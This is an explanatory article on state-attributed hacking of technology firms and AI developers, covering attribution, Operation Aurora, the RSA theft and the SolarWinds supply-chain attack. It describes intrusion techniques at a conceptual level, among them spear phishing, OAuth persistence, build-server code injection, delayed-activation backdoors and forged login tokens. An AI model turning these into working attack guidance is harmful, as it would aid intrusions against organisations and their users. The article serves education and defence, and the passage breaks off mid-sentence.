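# State-attributed cyber intrusions into AI developers and major technology firms

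## What is a state-attributed intrusion, and how does anyone know who did it?

A state-attributed intrusion is a break-in to a computer network that a company, a government or named investigators have publicly blamed on a government or on hackers working for one. Google, Microsoft and many of their suppliers have reported such break-ins since 2010, and in the past few years intruders have also reached systems that AI developers use. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey for the US Congress, lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government has attributed to other states. US intelligence chiefs rank China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the leading threats. The survey includes only attacks on the United States, as described by the US government, so it leaves out American and allied operations. The public knows about those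 mostly from leaked documents, journalists and accusations by other governments.

Some common terms in this field mean less than they seem to. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and its glossary, *Cyber Threats to Elections*, defines an attack as an attempt to damage, disrupt or manipulate a system. Quietly copying information is espionage, not an attack. Hackers who "targeted" a company tried something but may have failed. If they "compromised" a machine, they got in but may have done nothing more, since intruders often break into more machines than they use.

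### What a technology company has that a state might want

Much of the data that major technology firms hold belongs to their customers. A cloud provider stores the mail and documents of ministries, banks and other companies. Each organisation has its own separate area within the service, called a tenant. A spy agency that wants a minister's emails can break into either the ministry or the company that runs its mail.

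Another target is source code, the human-readable text from which a company builds working software. Intruders who can read it can look for flaws to use later against everyone who runs the program, and if they can alter it, they may be able to plant a flaw. Ken Westin of the security company Panther Labs made both points in SC Media's *Microsoft says Russia-backed Midnight Blizzard accessed its source code*, and argued that the code was more valuable to the intruders than the email they had read first.

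A signing key is a secret number that a company uses to sign login tokens and, in a similar way, software updates. A token is a digital pass, issued when a user logs in, that lets them use other parts of the service without entering their password again. The signature on an update lets customers' computers accept it as real. A thief with the right key can create tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords, which is why the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, compares these keys to crown jewels.

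AI developers also hold model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough hardware. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares their value to a thief. Stolen weights can be used immediately, without any research, but they provide only that one model's capability. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. A rival that learned this technique before its inventors published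 it would not have gained a model to run, but could have made any language model it trained much more usable.

Better methods halved the computing power an AI model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. These methods are harder to protect than model weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. The methods appear in code, design documents and chat messages, the staff who developed them know them, and some important ideas fit into a few sentences. An intruder who never reaches the weights may therefore still learn something valuable from staff email.

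An earlier RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), rates a developer's security from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker it can keep from stealing its model weights. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states.

### How an intrusion unfolds

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to know how Tarnfield, an invented AI developer with 300 employees, trains its models. Its hackers first rent servers in Tarnfield's country and relay their traffic through them so that it looks local. Investigators call such a server a hop point. The hackers also read what Tarnfield's staff have posted about their jobs.

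To get in, they could use a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix. They could try a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts so that no single account locks. Or they could attempt a supply-chain compromise, breaking into a company whose software Tarnfield installs and adding malware to the next update. They choose spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one person. An engineer gets an invitation to speak at a conference, opens the attached programme and unknowingly installs malware.

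The malware copies the token from the engineer's browser. The hackers can then use it to read the engineer's mail and chat from their own machines without a password. Tokens expire, so the hackers next register an OAuth application, a program with standing permission to act on accounts in a cloud service. They name it "Calendar Sync". Because it doesn't need the engineer's password, it will keep working after the engineer changes it.

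The hackers now look around and find an old chat thread where an administrator pasted the login for the server that holds the source code. They use it to get in. Moving from one system to the next can take weeks, and most of it looks like an employee at work. Finally, they pack the training code into encrypted files and send them out in small pieces through the rented servers while Tarnfield runs its backups. This step is called exfiltration. ODNI (2017) published a framework that divides campaigns into much the same stages, from preparation through a wider presence in the network to the extraction of data.

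Two months later, somebody notices that "Calendar Sync" has been opening mailboxes at night. Tarnfield keeps its logs for only 30 days, so the records of the break-in and the first copying are gone. The company can show that the hackers logged in to the code server, but not how much they took. Real victims are often in this position, and "we found no evidence that data left the network" can mean either that no data was taken or that the relevant logs are missing.

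### How investigators name a culprit

Attribution, the judgment of who was behind an intrusion, starts with the evidence the intruders left. According to the Congressional Research Service, investigators examine the methods and malware, then the servers that controlled the malware, then the likely motive. They compare all of this with earlier cases and rival explanations.

The malware at Tarnfield shares unusual code with a program from an older break-in at an embassy, and one rented server turned up in both cases. The hackers worked from nine to six in one country's time zone and stopped on its public holidays. They ignored the payroll and the customers' card numbers, which a criminal would have wanted, and searched for the names of training methods.

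None of this is proof, because hackers buy and steal each other's tools, two groups can rent the same server, and anyone can work odd hours. The case is stronger when independent clues point to the same suspect. Hackers could also plant clues to frame another country, which is called a "false flag". Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company Mandiant, suggested in SC Media's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* that states hold back from this because they do not want other states to start doing it. False flags may still be more common than they appear, since successful ones go undetected.

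Technical evidence also tends not to show which government, if any, was behind an intrusion. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes between the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and argues that naming the responsible party raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. Identifying that party usually takes informants, intercepted messages or access to the hackers' own computers. Private security firms seldom have these sources, and the Congressional Research Service notes that most have preferred to blame a group they track under a code name, without naming a country.

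Indictments give more of the evidence behind an attribution. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The 56-page indictment had appendices with each man's photograph and aliases, according to *Attribution by Indictment*. In the later case against Park Jin Hyok, whom the United States accuses of hacking for North Korea, investigators linked Gmail, Facebook and other accounts to the attacks. One account that the hackers had used for crime also contained an email with Park's CV attached, according to an article in the Italian magazine Formiche.

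### What "high confidence" means

Official attributions often include a confidence level. ODNI (2021) defines high confidence as a judgment based on consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps, few assumptions and little sign of deception. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or doubtful. ODNI adds that a high-confidence judgment is not a fact and may be wrong.

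The Congressional Research Service describes high confidence more strongly, as belief beyond a reasonable doubt with no viable alternative, which is close to the standard for a criminal conviction. Rob Joyce, then cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, said at a conference covered by SC Media that an attribution from the White House podium meant "100 percent". A National Intelligence University paper, written with information up to April 2019, found that intelligence agencies used different criteria for the same three confidence levels and that senior readers were confused about what the levels conveyed.

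Confidence also differs from likelihood. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and uses confidence to describe how good the basis for the estimate is. An attribution can become firmer over time. In January 2021, US officials judged the spying campaign that spread through software from the American company SolarWinds to be "likely of Russian origin". By April, the intelligence agencies had high confidence that a specific service, Russia's SVR, was responsible, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).

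Companies use ODNI's confidence terms without having the same evidence. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* copies the ODNI wording almost line for line, but replaces the mention of clandestinely obtained documents with "multiple sources (public and private)". High confidence can still be justified for either a company or a government.

### One group, several names

The SVR's hackers show how confusing the names of hacking groups can get. Microsoft calls them Midnight Blizzard. Until April 2023 Microsoft named groups after chemical elements, and The Hacker News' *Threat Actor Glossary* (2025) gives this group's old name as Nobelium. The security company CrowdStrike calls them Cozy Bear, and Mandiant calls them APT29, from "advanced persistent threat", an industry term for intruders who stay in a network for a long time. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue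 of hacking groups, lists 14 associated names for APT29.

Security firms use different names for the same group partly because each firm sees mainly its own customers' computers and names the cluster of break-ins it finds there. Two firms' clusters can overlap without being identical, so the claim that Nobelium is Cozy Bear is a finding that can change. Early in the SolarWinds investigation, Mandiant's owner used a provisional label, UNC2452, for the intruders. In 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a table that matches their names, but Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says there is no plan for a single standard, and CrowdStrike doubts that one is possible.

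### How much weight to give each kind of evidence

Readers outside the agencies have only the published evidence, and it varies a good deal in quality. Roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Kind of evidence | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Official inquiry | Investigators question the victim, other companies and government agencies, and publish their reasoning | Rare, and dependent on the records the victim kept |
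| Indictment | Prosecutors name people and set out facts they say they can prove | Suspects abroad seldom stand trial, so no defence lawyer tests the facts |
| Government statement | Agencies can draw on secret intelligence | Often a conclusion without the evidence |
| Company statement | The company has the logs | It chooses what to publish and has a reputation to protect |
| Filing to investors | The law punishes companies that mislead investors | Usually short, and often silent on the culprit |
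| Press report from unnamed sources | It can reveal what a company kept quiet | Nobody else can check the source or the motive |

The Congressional Research Service uses a similar ranking, with a court's guilty verdict at the top, but it puts victims' own accusations at the bottom, as conjecture. That seems too harsh for Google or Microsoft, which employ large teams of investigators and publish technical detail. Their accounts still call for caution, though, because Microsoft left an explanation of its 2023 break-in online for four months after admitting to the Cyber Safety Review Board that it was inaccurate. The ranking can also change with the question, since a government may know best who the hackers were, while only the victim may know which files they opened.

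Accused governments usually deny involvement or answer that nobody has shown any proof. When the Russian state news agency TASS reported the SolarWinds attribution, it said the White House documents contained no proof. Posa's *Toward attribution beyond a reasonable doubt* recounts that a Russian delegate at a 2018 security conference in Rome complained of countries that ignore the presumption of innocence and pick a guilty party on the principle of "highly likely". A denial is little help in deciding who is responsible, because guilty and innocent governments would both issue one. The complaint about evidence has more merit, since *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and few give a level of confidence. Governments have a reason to withhold evidence, because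 publishing an intercepted message would reveal to the other side which channel to stop using, but outsiders are then left to judge the accuser's record instead of the evidence.

### Theft without a break-in

A state or a rival company can also obtain AI technology without breaking into a network. In insider theft, an employee or contractor takes material they can already access for their job. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes to algorithmic secrets for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Insider theft and intrusion can overlap, since a spy agency may recruit an employee to give its hackers access. They can also be hard to tell apart. After the 2023 break-in, Microsoft had to consider whether an insider had stolen its signing key.

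Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company sends a competitor's model many questions and trains on the answers. The competitor's terms of use may forbid this, but the company gets the answers through the same service that paying customers use, without copying the weights or source code. Similar behavior in a new model and an older rival is therefore poor evidence of hacking. The new model's makers may have distilled the rival, hired people who had worked on it, read the same published papers or had the same idea.

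## What were the hackers who broke into Google in 2009 after?

Operation Aurora was a campaign of break-ins at Google and at least twenty other large companies that came to light in January 2010. The security company McAfee named it after a word in one of the hackers' files. According to *Google complaint highlights China-based hacking* (McDonald, 2010), hacked companies usually kept quiet, possibly because they feared losing their customers' trust. Google published a short account, but much of what has since come out about the hackers' aims comes from anonymous sources.

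### From a chat message to the source code

The hackers spent months finding out who at each company had access to source code and other valuable research, according to The Washington Times (2010). They looked these people up on Facebook, LinkedIn and similar sites. Then they sent them emails or instant messages that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew, with a link to a server in Taiwan.

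Opening the link was enough to infect a computer. The page behind it contained JavaScript, the code that browsers run to make web pages interactive, and McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* explains that this code exploited a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The code installed a back door, a hidden program through which the hackers could control the machine. Company firewalls block most connections from outside, but this program connected from inside, where firewalls are more permissive. George Kurtz, then McAfee's chief technology officer, investigated the attack for several victims and told The Washington Times that the hackers had infected very few computers. They had picked engineers and software testers with a lot of access.

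The hackers got into Google through an employee in China who used Microsoft's Messenger program, according to a New York Times story summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*. From that employee's computer they reached the computers of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and through those they gained control of the developers' code repository.

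### Why the code was easy to take

A repository stores successive versions of a program and lets engineers in many places work on it at once, so many people need access to it. About 8,000 Google engineers had access to a single server holding some 600 gigabytes, according to the trade magazine CIO. The server ran a product called Perforce. Kurtz told the magazine that companies protected such systems poorly and hardly monitored them. McAfee examined Perforce and found that the program sent passwords across the network unencrypted, let anonymous users create accounts and ran with more privileges than it needed.

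These flaws probably played no part in the break-ins. Alex Stamos of the security firm iSEC Partners told CIO that the hackers did not need them, because they already controlled engineers' computers that had access to the repository. Perforce (2010), which had its reputation to defend, independently gave a similar answer and added that many of the flaws came from running the trial version with its security switched off. Stamos thought the larger problem was that most engineers could open far more code than their work required, so a few infected machines exposed a great deal of it.

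Engineers can also change code, so a hacker with their permissions could too. According to SiliconANGLE, McAfee warned that the hackers could have made changes that ended up unnoticed in finished products. McAfee was describing what the access made possible, not tampering it had found.

### Google's announcement

On 12 January 2010 David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, wrote in *A new approach to China* that Google had detected the attack in mid-December, that it came from China and that the hackers had stolen intellectual property. He did not say what intellectual property they had stolen.

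Much of the statement was about censorship. Google had run a censored search engine for China, Google.cn, since 2006. Drummond wrote that the company was no longer willing to censor the results and might have to close the site and its Chinese offices. Two days later, the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *Google Day 2* (2010) reported that Google was still filtering searches as Chinese law required. In March, Google moved the service from the mainland to Hong Kong.

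### How many other companies?

Google counted "at least twenty other large companies" among the targets, in fields from finance to chemicals. In March 2010 Kurtz put the number at 30 or more, and perhaps as many as 100, according to eWeek. The following year his McAfee colleague Dmitri Alperovitch wrote in *Revealed* of Google and "two dozen other companies". Press reports often gave a figure of 34, which *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) repeats as a minimum. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote of "over two dozen companies, including Google". Alperovitch was by then the board's deputy chair, so its figure may not be independent of McAfee's.

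The counts may also measure different things. Google wrote that the hackers had "similarly targeted" the other companies, which could include failed attempts, while Kurtz was estimating how many companies they had broken into.

By early February 2010, McDonald reported, only the software maker Adobe and the web host Rackspace had joined Google in confirming that they were targets. Schwartz also lists Juniper, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley and Yahoo, but a press list is weaker evidence than a company's own admission. Microsoft denied that the hackers had breached its network.

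### The activists' email

Google said in a statement that "a primary goal" of the attack was to access the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but that the hackers had mostly failed. They appeared to have got into only two accounts, where they saw a subject line and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any email.

During the investigation, Google also found that outsiders had been routinely opening the accounts of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. Google described this discovery as independent of the attack. The outsiders had probably obtained the passwords through phishing or malware on the users' computers, not by breaching Google.

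Later reports often treated these two findings as one. The Washington Times, for example, reported that Google learned of the attack from an activist in New York whose account someone in Taiwan was also using, which sounds more like the password thefts. Someone evidently read dissidents' mail, but Google's statement does not support the common claim that the Aurora hackers did.

Google was in the best position to know which accounts the hackers had opened. Its judgment of what they wanted is harder to check, because Google did not explain in its statement how it had inferred their primary goal from two accounts they had only partly accessed. An attack on dissidents also gave Google a better reason to stop censoring its search results than a theft of code would have.

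### The login code

Later in 2010 The New York Times reported that the hackers had copied the source code of Gaia, the password system that controlled access to almost all of Google's web services. The theft took two days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*. The hackers apparently did not take any users' passwords, but there was concern that they might search the code for weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum noted that some risk would remain unless Google rewrote the whole system.

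The newspaper attributed this to an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation. Google had admitted to a theft of intellectual property, which is consistent with this account, but had not mentioned Gaia. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack*, however, states that Google had reported the theft of its search engine's source code, though Google's announcement contains no such admission. The Washington Times wrote that investigators suspected China of wanting Google's search technology for Baidu, Google's main Chinese competitor.

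The case for Gaia became stronger in 2024, when the Cyber Safety Review Board published what Google had told it about the group believed to be behind Aurora. The group had tried to learn where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers had worked on it, how the companies deployed those systems, and where and how they managed the cryptographic keys for login cookies. A login cookie is a small piece of data that a browser stores to show that its user has already logged in, so it does much the same job as a token.

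Such a key would be worth the effort to someone trying to read email because, like a token-signing key, it could open many accounts without their passwords. Google was describing the group's general habits, so its evidence does not prove that the hackers copied Gaia. But those habits closely match the unnamed source's story, including the detail that the hackers singled out the developers responsible.

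### The surveillance database

In May 2013 former US officials told The Washington Post that the hackers had also got into a Google database of court orders for the surveillance of Gmail accounts. Some of the orders came under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers spying and terrorism, according to SC Media's *Google hackers wanted to know which Chinese intel operatives were being watched*. A Chinese intelligence service could have used the database to find out which of its agents the Americans were watching. One former official told the Post that agents who knew they were being watched could destroy information and "get people out of the country".

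Part of the story had already appeared in January 2010, when the magazine Computerworld quoted an unnamed source who described malware reaching the internal system that Google used to answer search warrants. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, said that if the report was accurate, its earlier warnings had come true. The security expert Bruce Schneier also wrote at the time that the hackers had used this system to get into the activists' accounts.

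In April 2013, Microsoft official David Aucsmith seemed to provide stronger confirmation when he told a conference that the attackers had been "looking for the accounts that we had lawful wiretap orders on". After the Post's story appeared, he told SC Media that his statement had been imprecise and was based on press coverage of the Google attack, not on any Microsoft finding. The remaining evidence comes from unnamed people in 2010 and unnamed former officials in 2013, and it is unclear whether they had separate sources.

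Google declined to comment. The Post reported that the company had told the FBI about the database soon after discovering the breach, but then refused to let an FBI agent investigate at its headquarters. It is unclear how much the hackers learned from the database. One of the former officials cautioned that the operation might have been a deception meant to plant false information with American intelligence.

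### Do these accounts conflict?

The reports about what the hackers wanted mostly do not conflict. An intelligence service could want both the activists' mail and the list of surveillance orders, and the code for Gaia, Google's password system, might help it get into other accounts later. The hackers may also have seen the activists' details in a system for answering warrants, which might hold information such as an account's creation date and a subject line. That would explain why they saw so little, but Google has not confirmed it. Google did not mention the court orders in 2010, but this is weak evidence against the Washington Post's story because such orders are normally secret.

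The sources disagree about whether the motive was commercial. A Chinese source told American diplomats that the operation was "100 per cent political in nature" and was not meant to remove a competitor of Chinese search engines, according to Governance Now's *Cables link Chinese officials to Google penetration*. Some investigators, however, suspected that the hackers were interested in Google's search technology. Neither dissidents' email nor surveillance orders would explain why the hackers also attacked a chemical company. They may have had different instructions for different companies. The Washington Times reported that they had adapted their software to each victim's network and to the location of the data they wanted.

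The theft of intellectual property is the best established of these claims, since Google admitted it and had little reason to invent it. The hackers likely copied Gaia. The surveillance claim is plausible, but no named person with first-hand knowledge has confirmed it. If true, it would make Aurora a counterintelligence operation as well as a theft.

### Did the Chinese government direct it?

McDonald reports that Google told reporters it had "conclusive evidence" that the attacks came from China, but would not say whether the government was involved. Google still would not assign blame in late November 2010, when eWeek's *Chinese Government Ordered Hack on Google Servers* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company had not been "speculating as to the parties responsible".

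An attack from computers in China is not necessarily the work of the Chinese government, or even of anyone in China. McDonald noted that many Chinese computers were so poorly secured that hackers elsewhere could take them over and hide behind them. The malware was a better clue, because the security firm HBGary judged that its makers had probably worked in Chinese and had designed its control system for Chinese users. Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated* reported these findings but cautioned that hard evidence was still missing.

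Experts disagreed about how much skill the operation took. Gary Elliott, a cyberwarfare specialist, told The Washington Times that very few organisations could run some 30 coordinated attacks on American companies, and concluded that a large military or intelligence agency was responsible. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Damballa called the attack "more amateur than average", SiliconANGLE reported. Ollmann was looking at the network the hackers used to control infected machines, and a group can be careless about that while having excellent methods of breaking in.

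Later evidence made it less likely that the hackers were amateurs. In 2012 the security company Symantec published *The Elderwood Project*, a study of the same group, which is why some researchers call it the Elderwood group. The group was still active, and Symantec wrote that it "seemingly has an unlimited supply of zero-day vulnerabilities" (quoted in Schwartz). When others were about to discover one flaw, the group could switch to the next. Zero-days are hard to find and expensive to buy, so a steady supply suggests a backer with money, though it doesn't show who the backer was.

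Two of the hackers' targets, details of an activist's account and a list of suspected Chinese agents, would be hard for a criminal to sell but obviously useful to the Chinese authorities. That does not prove the government ordered the intrusion. In Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property*, Robert Graham of Errata Security doubted that it had, and argued that repressive governments encourage nationalist groups to do such work for them.

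The US government apparently knew more than it published. In March 2010 an unnamed official told The Washington Times that it could link the attack to Chinese government organs "with some confidence", but refused to give details that might help the hackers hide next time. In 2020 the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, obtained a 2010 report in which Cyber Command, the Pentagon's unit for computer warfare, worried that leaked diplomatic messages would reveal how much American agencies knew about an adversary's malware and servers. Vavra (2020), in *Cyber Command was worried that WikiLeaks dump would burn Operation Aurora intel*, takes this to suggest that the Pentagon knew who was behind Aurora. This is an inference, because the censored text names neither the operation nor China.

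*Google Update* (2010), a secret cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing dated 26 January, reported that a "well-placed contact" had blamed the Chinese government for the intrusions. The contact said they were directed at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the Communist Party. WikiLeaks gave the cable to newspapers later that year. The New York Times reported that it named two committee members as having overseen the operation, the propaganda chief Li Changchun and the security chief Zhou Yongkang. The Guardian reported that a Politburo member had searched for his own name on Google and found articles criticising him.

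Some headlines treated this as confirmation. Segal objected in *WikiLeaks, Google, and the Politburo* that it came from a single unknown source, who might not have been in a position to know. The Press Herald reported that The New York Times then interviewed the person cited in the cable, who denied knowing who had directed the attacks. Someone in China might well deny knowing this out of fear. Still, the cable shows only what the embassy had heard, and the passage that should give the details is blacked out in the published version.

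China rejected the accusation each time. Two days after Google's announcement, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Jiang Yu, said that Chinese law prohibited hacking. The industry ministry called any suggestion of government involvement "groundless". In December Jiang dismissed the claims in the cable as "ridiculous and not worth mentioning", according to Radio Free Asia's *China Denies Google Claims*. Unlike Google, the US Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, had asked for a public investigation, but Beijing had not responded by early February. State backing seems the most likely explanation for the group's resources and choice of targets, but who gave the orders, and at what level, remains unproven.

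### The theft from RSA

The Cyber Safety Review Board also links the Aurora group to a 2011 break-in at RSA, an American security company, and to Storm-0558, the hackers who got into government mailboxes hosted by Microsoft in 2023. The board relies partly on an unnamed source for the RSA link. RSA blamed a nation state in October 2011.

RSA sold a login system called SecurID. Its best-known form is a small device that displays a number, which changes about once a minute. An employee types in the number and a password or PIN, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. Each device calculates its numbers from the time and its own secret key. The employer's server has a copy of the key and does the same calculation to check the number the employee typed.

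The hackers stole secret keys of this kind, according to the board. Tens of millions of people used SecurID at the time. Anyone who has a device's key can work out the number it is showing without touching the device. To log in as the device's owner, they would still need the owner's password or PIN and would have to know which key belonged to whom. They could try to get both by phishing.

The hackers appear to have been interested in RSA's customers. In June 2011 RSA acknowledged that attackers had used the stolen information to try to break into Lockheed Martin, the American defence contractor. That month Route Fifty's *Google says Gmail hack came from China* (2011) linked to a report that hackers had got into "another major defense contractor", with SecurID devices "likely involved".

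## How did one software update let Russian hackers into technology companies in 2020?

After the theft from RSA, hackers still had to attack each of RSA's customers separately. In 2020 another group got thousands of organisations to install its malware themselves, by hiding it in updates from SolarWinds, an American supplier they trusted. The company's Orion software helps technicians monitor and manage an organisation's internal network. Many Fortune 500 companies and a large part of the US government used Orion, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Malware is easy to hide in such software because the software normally communicates with many machines on a network, so a little extra traffic doesn't look odd.

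### How the hackers got into SolarWinds

SolarWinds could not establish how the hackers first got in. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which the company published in May 2021, lists three likely routes: a zero-day flaw in another company's product, a password attack such as a password spray, or a deceptive message such as a phishing email. The company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

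SolarWinds also revised the date of the break-in to an earlier one. In January 2021 it said that the hackers had first reached its software development systems on 4 September 2019. By May it had found evidence that they had been in those systems, and in the company's email, by about January 2019, almost two years before the campaign became public.

The hackers spent the time studying the company. They used stolen logins, read certain employees' email and moved files to a server from which they could send them out. SolarWinds believes some of these files contained source code for Orion and other products, but could not determine what was in them. Another file may have held data from the website where customers manage their accounts, including names, email addresses and the network addresses of computers that had downloaded SolarWinds software. Such data would have helped the hackers work out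 who ran Orion, though SolarWinds does not say they used it this way.

### Changing the program during the build

A build server compiles source code into a program that computers can run. The hackers used a tool that investigators named Sunspot to alter a copy of SolarWinds' source code during compilation, leaving the original in the company's repository unchanged. CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had brought in to help with the investigation, explains how the tool worked in *SUNSPOT*.

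In October 2019 the hackers tested whether they could insert code into Orion. The copy of Sunspot that CrowdStrike examined dates from 20 February 2020. Once a second, it checked whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, Sunspot replaced one of Orion's source files with a version that contained a back door. After the server compiled the altered file, Sunspot put the original back, so a programmer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen nothing wrong.

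A failed build was the main danger for the hackers, because SolarWinds' engineers would have looked for the cause. Sunspot therefore checked the original file's digital fingerprint before replacing it, and left the build alone if the fingerprint wasn't the one the hackers expected. The hackers also surrounded their code with instructions that suppress compiler warnings, and they built in a way to stop Sunspot without leaving a half-altered file behind. The encryption key they used also appears in several popular video games. CrowdStrike thought it plausible that the hackers chose it for that reason, since a security program that searched for the key would also flag the games.

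SolarWinds then signed the finished update as usual. The security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, examined one infected file that SolarWinds had signed on 24 March 2020 (*Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, 2020). A valid signature means that a file came from SolarWinds and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The infected file met both conditions because the hackers had made their change before SolarWinds signed it. They didn't need to steal the signing key, and a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

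### From thousands of installations to a few victims

SolarWinds released the infected versions between March and June 2020. The back door, which FireEye named Sunburst, did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days. Such a delay makes it harder to connect strange behaviour with a recent update. A customer who tested the update for a week before installing it everywhere would have found no sign of trouble.

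After the delay, Sunburst checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network. It also looked for security software and switched off some security services. If it found certain analysis programs running, it stopped and tried again later.

Sunburst then contacted the hackers through the domain name system, which converts names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. It looked up a newly generated name that included a coded version of the victim's network name. The hackers ran the server that answered these requests, so they could see which organisation each one came from. FireEye judged that they probably used the answers to choose their victims. Some answers made Sunburst shut down permanently. Others directed it to a second server, from which the hackers could make it copy files or run programs. Sunburst disguised its traffic to that server as the usage reports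 that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

Giving up access to thousands of networks reduced the risk that someone would find an active infection and discover the whole operation. It also left fewer networks that needed people to work on them. Once inside a chosen network, the hackers moved around with stolen logins, using different accounts from the ones they had used to enter. They rented servers in the victim's country and gave them the names of machines the victim already had. When they could log in remotely like an employee, they often removed the back door.

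The rented servers also hid the hackers from American intelligence agencies. Anne Neuberger, then the US deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) that these agencies largely cannot see into private networks, and that the hackers made the operation even harder to see by launching it from inside the United States.

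### How many organisations did the hackers enter?

SolarWinds warned all of its Orion customers in December 2020, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. That month, Stubbs and Satter of Reuters reported the company's count of customers who had downloaded an infected version. Neuberger gave figures for the agencies and companies that the hackers then entered, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) later estimated how many systems had been exposed.

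| What was counted | Number | Who counted, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Orion customers that SolarWinds warned | About 33,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Customers that downloaded an infected version | Fewer than 18,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 |
| Computer systems that the hackers could have spied on or disrupted | More than 16,000 | White House, April 2021 |
| US federal agencies entered | 9 | White House, February 2021 |
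| Private companies entered | About 100 | White House, February 2021 |
| Customers hacked through Sunburst | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, May 2021 |

SolarWinds objected to the common use of 18,000 as the number of victims. Even *Russia*, the press release in which the UK government blamed the SVR, states that SolarWinds had confirmed that 18,000 organisations "were affected". But some customers had downloaded the update and never installed it, and others had installed it on servers with no internet connection, where Sunburst could not reach the hackers. Of the remaining servers, only a very small proportion had any contact with the hackers' second server.

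SolarWinds based its estimate of fewer than 100 on a sample of domain name system requests rather than on checks of each customer's network. The company also stood to benefit from a low number, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, later sued it over its statements about security. But its estimate is close to the White House's, and both are far below the early reports, cited by SecurityWeek, of more than 250 breached organisations.

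The two low figures may not cover the same victims. SolarWinds counted only customers whom the hackers had reached through Sunburst. The White House count may include organisations that the hackers entered in other ways. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was investigating other routes, according to its *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*. Neuberger also warned that the investigation was at an early stage and might find more victims.

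### How the hackers forged login tokens

Sunburst gave the hackers access to a victim's office network, but many victims kept their email in Microsoft's cloud. The hackers forged authentication tokens to get from the office network into the cloud.

An organisation that uses both an office network and a cloud service often wants its staff to log in only once. It can arrange this by running its own login server and configuring the cloud service to trust it. When an employee logs in at the office, the server issues a token that identifies the employee and signs it with the organisation's signing key. The cloud service checks the signature and lets the employee in without requiring a password.

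Hackers who control the office network can copy that signing key from the login server. They can then forge a token that records the finance director as having just logged in and passed any second check, such as a code sent to a phone. They sign the token with the stolen key and send it to the cloud service from their own computer. The signature is genuine, so the service opens the director's mailbox. Each key works only for the organisation that owns it, so the hackers had to steal one from every victim whose tokens they wanted to forge.

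Microsoft said the weakness came from letting office systems authenticate cloud users, which gives anyone who breaks into the office network an opportunity to attack the cloud service too. Changing everyone's password does not help, because the hackers never used the passwords. The organisation has to make sure the hackers can no longer steal its signing key, then replace it. Neuberger said that the hackers had concentrated on "the identity part of the network, which is the hardest to clean up".

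### Microsoft

On 31 December 2020, Microsoft disclosed that the hackers had used an internal account to view some of its source code, according to TechTarget. Microsoft published the results of its full investigation on 18 February 2021.

The hackers opened the first file in late November 2020. Microsoft noticed unusual activity in December and secured the accounts they were using, but they kept trying to get back in until early January. In nearly all the repositories they reached, they ran a search and opened only a few of the files it found. From a small number they also downloaded code. Microsoft lists three products:

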